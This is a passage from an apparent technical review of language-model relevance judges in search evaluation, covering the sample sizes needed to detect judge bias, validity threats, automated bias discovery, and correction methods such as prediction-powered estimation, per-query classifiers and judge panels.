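None of these studies crossed relevance judges with search systems. The formula for related-ranker bias given earlier is the same regression with β fixed at 1. Fixing β could mislead if a lenient judge compresses the gaps between systems, because weak systems would then gain more than strong ones for reasons unrelated to affinity.

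### How many pairs a test needs

If a judge has no preference between lists and prose, it should choose the list on about 50% of pairs. Suppose its true rate is 55%. A test at the 5% significance level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the preference, needs

n = (1.96 × √(0.50 × 0.50) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² / 0.05² ≈ 780 independent pairs

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of pairs:

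| True preference | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 70% | 47 |

The number of pairs needed to detect a human-adjusted difference of five points depends on how often the judge and people disagree. If they disagree on 30% of pairs, as in the table above, the test needs about 940.

Several pairs from one query count for less than the same number from different queries. If the judge misreads "do goldfish grow", the misreading can affect every pair for that query, so the tenth pair adds little information. With m pairs per query and a correlation of ρ between the results for the same query,

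effective number of pairs = total pairs / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

To test for position bias, Yu and colleagues sampled up to 60 pairs per query, or at most 2,580 pairs for the 43 queries from 2019. If ρ were 0.1, 2,580 pairs would be equivalent to only about 370 independent ones. Even unlimited pairs per query would be equivalent to no more than 43/0.1 = 430 independent pairs, so a reliable test for a 55% preference would need more queries. Researchers can account for the correlation within queries when calculating a confidence interval by resampling whole queries instead of single pairs.

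Collecting more verdicts reduces noise but not bias. Han and Kim examined 23 pairs of systems in which voters clearly preferred one system. With 25 verdicts per pair, Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably picked the voters' favourite in 22 pairs. Luna failed to do so in 16 pairs, even with the largest samples tested (up to 100 verdicts). Luna ran with reasoning turned off, which may have contributed.

### Threats to validity

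**An edit can change relevance.** If turning a list into prose drops an item, a lower grade is correct. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with using a model to make wrong answers more persuasive. The edited answers were supposed to stay wrong, but a model-based check found that the "wrong" answer matched the right one in 8.5% of edited pairs, compared with 6.6% of the original pairs. Human reviewers then examined 1,341 edited pairs on which a judge had chosen the "wrong" answer in both orders, and removed 163 (12%) because the two answers agreed. Bad edits are therefore likely to be more common among a judge's apparent errors than in the full sample.

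**A model checks its own rewrites.** Yu and colleagues tested for length bias using summaries and expansions that Gemini 2.5 Flash both wrote and checked. A model that overlooks a missing date when writing may overlook it again when checking. People should grade a random sample of both versions without knowing which is which. Even if they find no faults in 100 edits, the true rate of faulty edits could be as high as 3%.

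NIST's labels from 2019 and 2020 are public, so a judge model may have been trained on them. A judge that has memorized a label will look more accurate than it is. It may also look more sensitive to edits, because it can reproduce the memorized grade for the original text but has to grade the edited version without one. Comparing two rewrites reduces this problem, since neither was in the training data.

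Contamination is hard to rule out. Thomas and colleagues reported that, in early tests, their model could not reproduce documents or labels from the 2004 TREC collection above chance. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of models that grade essays, tested whether its judges could continue the published essays word for word and detected no memorisation. The study notes that such tests are weak and do not prove the data are clean, so it gave most weight to the newer of its two essay collections.

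**One prompt stands for all prompts.** Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025), in *A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment*, gave 15 researchers and 15 language models the same guidelines and had each write prompts for yes-or-no, graded and pairwise judging. They kept the prompts of 12 writers from each group and ran them on passages from the 2020 and 2021 Deep Learning tracks. The table shows average agreement with NIST's labels, with the standard deviation (calculated from the published variance) in brackets. Agreement is κ for the first two tasks and the share of correct choices for pairs:

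| Judge | Prompt writers | Yes or no | Four grades | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Models | 0.43 (0.05) | 0.22 (0.03) | 0.85 (under 0.03) |
| GPT-4o | People | 0.27 (0.31) | 0.22 (0.03) | 0.58 (0.37) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Models | 0.30 (0.10) | 0.03 (0.04) | 0.44 (0.26) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | People | 0.17 (0.20) | 0.10 (0.05) | 0.33 (0.27) |
| Mistral 7B | Models | 0.41 (0.03) | 0.01 (0.06) | 0.57 (0.12) |
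| Mistral 7B | People | 0.24 (0.23) | 0.00 (0.07) | 0.44 (0.27) |

Arabzadeh and Clarke describe graded labels as the most sensitive to the prompt, but in this table the absolute spread is mostly larger for the other two tasks. Their description fits better when the spread is measured relative to average agreement, because the small models' agreement on grades was close to zero. GPT-4o's wide spread with human-written prompts suggests that a few of those prompts failed almost completely. UMBRELA's prompt was among the best for grading with all three judges.

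Expert-written prompts do not remove the problem. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (Arabzadeh and Clarke, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which seven research groups labeled the same passages with their own prompts and tools, and none reached a κ above 0.45 with human labels. Which judge ranks first can also depend on the prompt. Mikhailov and colleagues tried three prompts in seven languages on five criteria, and the same judge came first with all three prompts in only four of the 35 combinations of language and criterion. These studies measured agreement with people, not the size of a particular bias, so a team testing for a preference should repeat the test with several prompts and report the range.

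**Confidence and explanations do not reveal errors.** In the small models that Yu and colleagues tested, when swapping two passages reversed a model's choice, its confidence was still above 0.95 in both orders about 75% of the time. Mikhailov and colleagues had people read only a judge's explanation and say which response it supported. When the judge's verdict was wrong, the explanation supported that verdict 87% of the time and the correct one 2% of the time.

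### Finding preferences nobody has named

All of these tests require a suspected preference, such as one for lists or length. A team without one can start with the cases in which a judge and a person choose different passages. The team records many features of each passage, such as the number of digits, headings and long words, and uses a regression to find the features that the judge weights more heavily than people do. With 200 features and a 5% significance level, about ten will appear to matter by chance. The team should therefore test the strongest features on new queries, then use paired edits to confirm those that still appear to matter.

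Language models can also propose the features, as they did in Valentini and colleagues' study of first-stage retrievers. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) addresses the same problem for judges. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated explanations for a reward model's scores on 50 pairs of responses and kept those that held up when the text was changed. It found six candidate biases, including preferences for redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. Fifty pairs are too few to show how common each bias is.

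*BiasScope* automates more of the search. The process starts with seven known biases and repeats these steps up to four times:

1. A "teacher" model rewrites the wrong answer in each pair to appeal to one of the known biases.
2. The judge chooses between the two answers and explains its choice. When it is wrong, it has to explain its reasoning further.
3. The teacher reads these explanations, names possible new biases and merges duplicates.
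4. The teacher applies each new bias to a separate test set. If the judge's error rate rises, the bias joins the list.

Lai and colleagues found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small open models, including preferences for novel information and for answers that match the source's exact wording. Editing answers to trigger these biases raised the judges' error rates by 6.9 percentage points on average. The test questions had objectively right answers, so choosing the edited answer was a mistake regardless of what people might prefer.

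The number of biases is probably too high, because step 4 accepts any increase in errors, however small. An edit with no real effect would pass about half the time. Many of the edits also made the answers longer. In a separate test on two judges, the edits raised the error rate by about 21 points, but by only 2 points after the team cut the edited answers to their original length. Cutting may have removed some of the persuasive text, so the 2 points could be an underestimate. Answers that the teacher had only lengthened, then cut in the same way, caused slightly fewer errors than the originals, which suggests that some of the 2 points come from something other than length.

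Another approach is to look inside the model with a *probe*, a simple predictor trained to recover a feature, such as a passage's BM25 score, from the numbers the model computes while processing the passage. *Probing Ranking LLMs* (2024) probed language-model rerankers for the statistics behind traditional word-matching methods and found that different models trained on the same data encode very similar statistics. But a model can encode a feature without using it. To show that the model uses it, researchers have to change the internal numbers and see whether the ranking changes.

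*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) takes that further step for reward models. It identifies individual neurons linked to length, paragraphs, overlap, exclamation marks and bold text, and intervenes on them while the model runs. Both studies start from a list of known features, and the second notes that its method may not extend to biases outside its list. So far, no published study seems to have discovered an unsuspected preference by probing a relevance judge or reranker.

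## Correcting biased judgments

Shuffling the candidates reduces position bias, and removing a style direction from text vectors reduces source bias, but neither works against other biases. More general corrections can reduce errors even when nobody has identified the cause. These corrections change how the judge grades, compare its labels with a sample of human labels, or combine several judges.

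### Grading relevance in parts

Farzi and Dietz (2025), in *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments*, divide relevance into four criteria. A model grades the passage from 0 to 3 on each one, in separate prompts:

- **Exactness:** how precisely the passage answers the query.
- **Topicality:** whether it is about the whole query, not just one word of it.
- **Coverage:** how much of the passage is about the query and related topics.
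- **Contextual fit:** whether it provides relevant background.

The model then assigns a final grade in response to a fifth prompt, which contains the query, the passage and the four grades. In a simpler version, software adds up the four grades instead. A total of 10 or more becomes a grade of 3, 7 to 9 becomes 2, 5 or 6 becomes 1, and anything lower becomes 0.

For the query "do larger lobsters become tougher when cooked", Llama 3 8B graded a passage that warns against overcooking lobster tails. It gave the passage a 1 for exactness and a 2 on each of the other three criteria. Its final grade was 2, the same as the human assessor's. A reader who finds this too generous can see from the scores that the model marked the passage down for not answering the query, but that the other three criteria outweighed this.

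The table compares this method with UMBRELA's single prompt, run on the same models. Each figure is the τ between two rankings of systems by NDCG@10, one based on the model's labels and the other on human labels. LLMJudge is a collection based on the 2023 Deep Learning track.

| Model | Data | Four criteria, final prompt | Four criteria, added up | UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-large | LLMJudge | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
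| FLAN-T5-large | 2020 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| FLAN-T5-large | 2019 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3 8B | LLMJudge | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2020 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2019 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | LLMJudge | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2020 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2019 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

The method clearly helped FLAN-T5-large, the smallest model, but made little difference to the others. A single criterion sometimes did better than all four. For example, exactness alone reached 0.95 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama on the 2020 data. Some of the benefit may therefore come from asking a small model a simpler question.

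Splitting the grade did not remove leniency. On LLMJudge, Llama 3 8B's final grades averaged 1.47, compared with 0.90 for the assessors, according to the published counts. The model was wrong by at least two grades on 23% of the passages, and its grade was too high in 92% of these cases. On the 2019 data, when systems were ranked by MAP, which treats every passage as either relevant or not, the Spearman correlation with the human ranking was only 0.35. Leniency may also explain this low correlation.

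The same model grades every criterion, so if query words sway it, they can bias all four grades. The method also took 5.4 times as long as UMBRELA with Llama 3 8B, though only about 1.3 times as long with FLAN-T5-large. Requiring the model to give a reason before the grade adds structure with less computation. Fernandes and colleagues found that this did not reduce leniency either, but it made system rankings more stable and accurate.

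### Correcting an average with a human sample

*Prediction-powered estimation* leaves the judge as it is and uses a small human sample to measure its average error. Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Confidence Intervals for Information Retrieval Evaluation Using Generative A.I*, applied it to search:

corrected average = judge's average on everything + average of (human − judge) on the sample

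Suppose a judge calls 60% of 10,000 passages relevant, and people label a random 500 of them. On those 500, the judge calls 62% relevant and people call 45% relevant, so the judge is 17 points too high. The corrected estimate for the full set is 60 − 17 = 43%. This is lower than the 45% from human labels because the judge's labels suggest that the sample contained a slightly higher share of relevant passages than the full set.

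The 95% confidence interval is approximately

corrected average ± 1.96 × √(s²/n + v/N)

Here n is the number of passages people labelled and N is the number the judge labelled. The variance of the judge's labels, v, is 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24, which adds almost nothing once divided by 10,000. The width therefore depends mainly on s², the variance of the difference between human and judge labels.

A judge can be 17 points too high in different ways. It might wrongly accept 17% of the passages and never wrongly reject any, or it might wrongly accept 27% and wrongly reject 10%. The average error is the same, but s² is not:

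| Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected | s² | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 0% | 0.14 | 43% ± 3.4 |
| 20% | 3% | 0.20 | 43% ± 4.0 |
| 27% | 10% | 0.34 | 43% ± 5.2 |

The 500 human labels alone give 45% ± 4.4, so adding the last judge makes the estimate less precise. A later version of the method avoids this by multiplying the judge's labels by a weight between 0 and 1 in both parts of the formula. A weight of 0 uses only the human labels. The best weight for the judge in the middle row is about 0.57, which gives 43.9% ± 3.6. For the judge in the last row, the best weight is about 0.29, which gives an interval of ± 4.2.

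More model labels would help little. With the middle judge and no weighting, a million model labels would narrow the interval only from ±4.0 to ±3.9, while 2,000 human labels would narrow it to ±2.2.

This method corrects totals but not individual verdicts. In the example, the judge accepted 6,000 passages and the true number of relevant passages is probably near 4,300, but the calculation doesn't show which passages the judge got wrong. The method also treats the human labels as correct, so it doesn't remove any preference that the labelers share with the judge.

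### Prediction-powered estimation in practice

Search measures such as NDCG give one score per query, so researchers sample whole queries and correct the average score. Oosterhuis and colleagues tested this on BM25's results, with FLAN-UL2 as the judge. On the Deep Learning data for 2019 to 2022, BM25's DCG@10 was 8.25 with human labels and 12.93 with the judge's labels. The corrected 95% intervals still contained the true value at least 95% of the time with fewer than 20 human-labelled queries, while a standard method that used only the human labels needed at least 40. But the corrected intervals were wider, which partly explains why they contained the true value more often.

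The team's other method, *conformal risk control*, raises and lowers the judge's predicted grades until the resulting range contains the human score often enough on the labelled queries. It needed slightly more human labels, but it produced narrower intervals and can give a separate one for each query. Both methods' intervals remained reliable when the team corrupted the judge's predictions, but they became wider than those from human labels alone once the predictions were mostly reversed.

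Divekar and Majumder (2026), in *PRECISE*, adapted prediction-powered estimation to precision over the top K results (Precision@K) and tested it on Amazon product searches. With 30 human-labelled queries alone, the standard error of Precision@4 was 4.45 percentage points. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, reports that adding 60,000 queries judged by Claude 3 Sonnet reduced it to 3.50 for $946. The smaller Claude 3 Haiku reduced it to 3.86 for $79. The size of the gain is uncertain because another table in *PRECISE* gives a standard error of 4.45 with Sonnet and 60,000 queries, no better than human labels alone, but 3.67 with 3,000 queries.

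The team also used the method to test a query-rewriting feature for an Indian shopping service before launching it. Experts spent two hours labelling results for 100 queries, and a model judged results for 8,400 more. The model's labels alone could not separate the existing search from two rewriting prompts, because they inflated all three scores. The corrected estimates ranked the three versions in the same order as a later live test, in which the best version raised daily sales by about 4%. That version also scored higher than the existing search on the human labels alone, with a Precision@4 of 65.7% against 61.1%, so it is unclear how much the model's labels contributed.

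The correction fails if the human sample does not represent the queries being scored. For example, labels collected in spring may not reveal a judge's errors on holiday shopping queries. Using earlier labels to choose which results to label next also breaks the usual assumptions. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to handle such adaptive labeling when ranking language models.

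To compare two search systems, researchers can apply the correction to the difference between their scores. If the judge gives extra credit to a system related to it, the sample of human judgments will reveal this. If neither system is related to the judge, the correction may change their scores but not their order. *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) found that a judge's bias varied between datasets and measures but was about the same for every retrieval system tested, so the systems kept their order.

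Han and Kim cite a proof that a judge whose bias is corrected can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half if the judge is no more accurate than the systems it evaluates.

### A separate classifier for each query

A team that needs corrected labels for individual passages can train a model on one assessor's labels for one query. Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues (2025) did this with the reranker monoT5 in *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs*. They kept its original weights fixed and trained a small set of extra weights for each query. The classifiers are meant to fill gaps in a test collection when a new system finds unlabelled passages.

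The team compared the classifiers with five prompted models, including GPT-4o, on the 2020 Deep Learning data. Each model used two prompts, with and without eight labelled examples. The table shows agreement with NIST's labels (Krippendorff's α, which, like κ, corrects for chance) and the average Spearman correlation between system rankings:

| Source of missing labels | Agreement (α) | Ranking by NDCG@10 | Ranking by NDCG@50 |
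|---|---|---|---|
| Count as irrelevant | −0.34 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Prompted models | 0.32 to 0.58 | 0.64 to 0.85 | 0.79 to 0.87 |
| Classifiers, 64 labels per query | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Classifiers, 128 labels per query | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Classifiers, 256 labels per query | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

The agreement figures probably overstate the classifiers' performance. Gienapp and colleagues measured agreement on the complete set of labels, which seems to include the passages used for training. The 2020 data have only about 211 labels per query on average, so a classifier trained on up to 256 labels would have little left to predict. The result with 64 training labels is the most informative, but even then about 30% of the passages may have been training examples.

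For system rankings, the classifiers' advantage was statistically significant in every comparison at a depth of 50 results. At a depth of ten, the classifiers with 128 labels were not significantly better than any of the four best prompted judges.

The classifiers were less precise on the 2004 TREC collection Robust04, whose documents differ from the web passages monoT5 originally learned from. A classifier also copies its assessor's mistakes, so one trained on the 2019 labels for the Thai query could learn to label passages about the flag as relevant.

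Gienapp and colleagues argue that these classifiers avoid circularity because none of them can rank results for other queries. But they all start from monoT5, so they could still favour systems that rank with monoT5 or a similar model. The classifiers also stop being valid judges if developers use them in a search system or to train one, because that system would then have learned from the test labels.

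### Panels and shared errors

If human labels are scarce, researchers can have several models vote. If nine judges each wrongly accept 10% of irrelevant passages and their errors are independent, a majority vote will wrongly accept only about 0.1%.

Majority voting amplifies a strong bias that all the judges share. Suppose each of nine judges accepts 70% of irrelevant passages that open with the query, and their errors on these passages are otherwise independent. A majority will then accept 90% of them. The vote cuts correct rejections from 30% to 10% and makes the wrong answer look more certain.

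Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how independent real judges are. Nine models from seven families decided how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, then

effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

On the first dataset, φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent ones. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such item. These are the shares of correct answers on the three datasets:

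| Dataset | Majority of nine | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |

Kohli estimates that nine judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy on MNLI if their errors had been independent. Better vote weighting closed at most 11% of gaps like this between actual and independent judges, even when the correct answers were used to set the weights.

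The comparison with the best judge is somewhat unfair to panels, because identifying the best judge requires human labels. The average judge was right on 67.5% of the MNLI items, so the panel was a better choice than a model picked at random. Kohli did not test relevance grading. Part of the correlation may come from items on which people disagreed.

### Training judges to agree

A consensus can also serve as a training target. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten models compare chatbot answers and converted each judge's choices into Elo ratings, which rise after a win and fall after a loss. A small network then adjusted how much each comparison changed the ratings. Its inputs included how closely the two answers resembled the judge's own, a possible sign of self-preference. The network learned without human labels to bring each judge's ratings closer to the average of all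 ten.

On 100 new questions, the adjustment raised the average correlation between the judges' ratings and a human ranking from 0.65 to 0.81. Before the adjustment, the judges rated their own models between 21% below and 56% above the other judges' average. Afterward, the range was between 15% below and 4% above.

The rise in correlation with human judgments matters most, since the method was trained to make judges agree with one another. Part of the rise probably comes from pulling poor judges towards the average, which averaging the ratings would also do. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can make a very good judge slightly worse and may reinforce a bias that most judges share, such as a preference for long answers.

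### Repeating a comparison with another judge

A team without human labels may check a result by repeating it with a model from another company. Han and Kim tested this in their preregistered study, using the Arena votes described earlier. They predicted that the judges would rank the nine chatbots much as voters did, with a median τ above 0.8, but the median was 0.67. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reached 0.89, Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 reached 0.67, and GPT-6 Luna reached only 0.17. A majority vote of all five reached 0.78, below the scores of the two best judges.

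For the 23 pairs with a clear favourite among voters, the table shows how many each judge, or each combination of judges, could decide, and how many of its decisions matched the voters':

| Judge | Pairs decided | Matching voters |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 23 | 22 |
| Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
| Luna | 14 | 7 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite agree | 23 | 22 |
| Haiku and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |
| Flash-Lite and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |

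Requiring two judges to agree raised average accuracy from 80% to 90%, but only because it removed many of Luna's wrong conclusions. It did not improve on Haiku and Flash-Lite, because their only mistake was one they both made. Any combination that included Luna also left only 35% of the pairs decided. Without human votes, a team could not know whether one of its two judges was poor.

The study was small, and the researchers dropped a sixth judge after seeing some of the results. It also measured agreement with Arena's voters, whose preferences may differ from those of trained assessors.

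Dietz and colleagues suggest a safer panel for search evaluation that excludes any judge related to the system being scored. But if each system has a different panel, one may score higher only because its panel left out a strict judge. To avoid this, researchers can compare two systems using only judges unrelated to both.

### Conditions for using a model as a judge

Dietz names four conditions under which model judges can give reliable results:

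1. The judge is independent of the systems it scores. They do not share a model family, prompts or training signals.
2. The judge answers narrow questions that people can inspect, instead of giving one overall grade.
3. The evaluation relies on human material that a model cannot guess, such as a list of facts that a good answer should contain.
4. People check the judge again in every round, using current systems and new human judgments.

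An evaluator can choose to meet the last three, but independence also depends on what developers build. Dietz acknowledges that it is becoming harder for people to write material that a model cannot guess. Dietz and colleagues propose testing whether a model can guess the hidden material by having it predict that material and checking whether the predictions rank systems in the same order as the material itself.

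Human checks can also fail, because people who see a model's label before giving their own are more likely to agree with it, even when it is wrong. Dietz and colleagues therefore suggest planting wrong labels among the model's and rewarding checkers who find them. For prediction-powered estimation, it is simpler to hide the model's labels, because people who were swayed by them would make the judge's error look smaller than it is.

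Dietz objects that developers can build such safeguards into a ranker. This objection already applies to criteria-based grading, which also improves search results when used for reranking. It is weaker against prediction-powered estimation, because knowing the formula doesn't help a developer predict how people will label new queries. But it applies there too if the organisers publish those labels and reuse them.

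### Costs in three settings

A research benchmark justifies the most human work because researchers may reuse its labels for years to compare strong systems, including some that resemble the judge. Training topic-specific classifiers for 50 queries with 128 labels each would take 6,400 human labels, or about 52 hours of work at the pace of TREC's eighth round. These labels can extend an existing collection, but new systems still need a fresh human sample. If a benchmark reports only average scores, prediction-powered estimation takes less human work, since 500 labels would take about four hours at the same pace.

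A company evaluating its own search engine can tolerate more labelling error in early tests because live tests with users can catch mistakes later. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (2025) describes a small language model that labels 150,000 results in 30 minutes on one graphics processor. Its labels matched human ones exactly 73.7% of the time and were within one grade 91.7% of the time. Pinterest uses them to compare two versions of its search, so errors that affect both versions equally cancel out. A few hours of human labelling before a major change would help reveal errors that affect one version more than the other.

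Dietz and colleagues describe a different approach at the design company Canva, where developers cannot read users' private files. A language model generates a document, similar documents that could be confused with it, and a query that someone might use to find the original document again. The right answer is already known, so the test needs no relevance judge. Canva then tests promising changes with real users. The method suits searches for one particular item, but not queries with many partly relevant results.

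**A live reranker** has to order results while the user waits, with no human labels for the new query. Prediction-powered estimation cannot correct the order, and a panel of nine models would require running all nine for every search. Training the reranker beforehand, either to ignore position or on labels from criteria-based grading, adds no model calls at search time. The team should then have people label a sample of the results, because evaluating the reranker with the judge used to train it would be circular.
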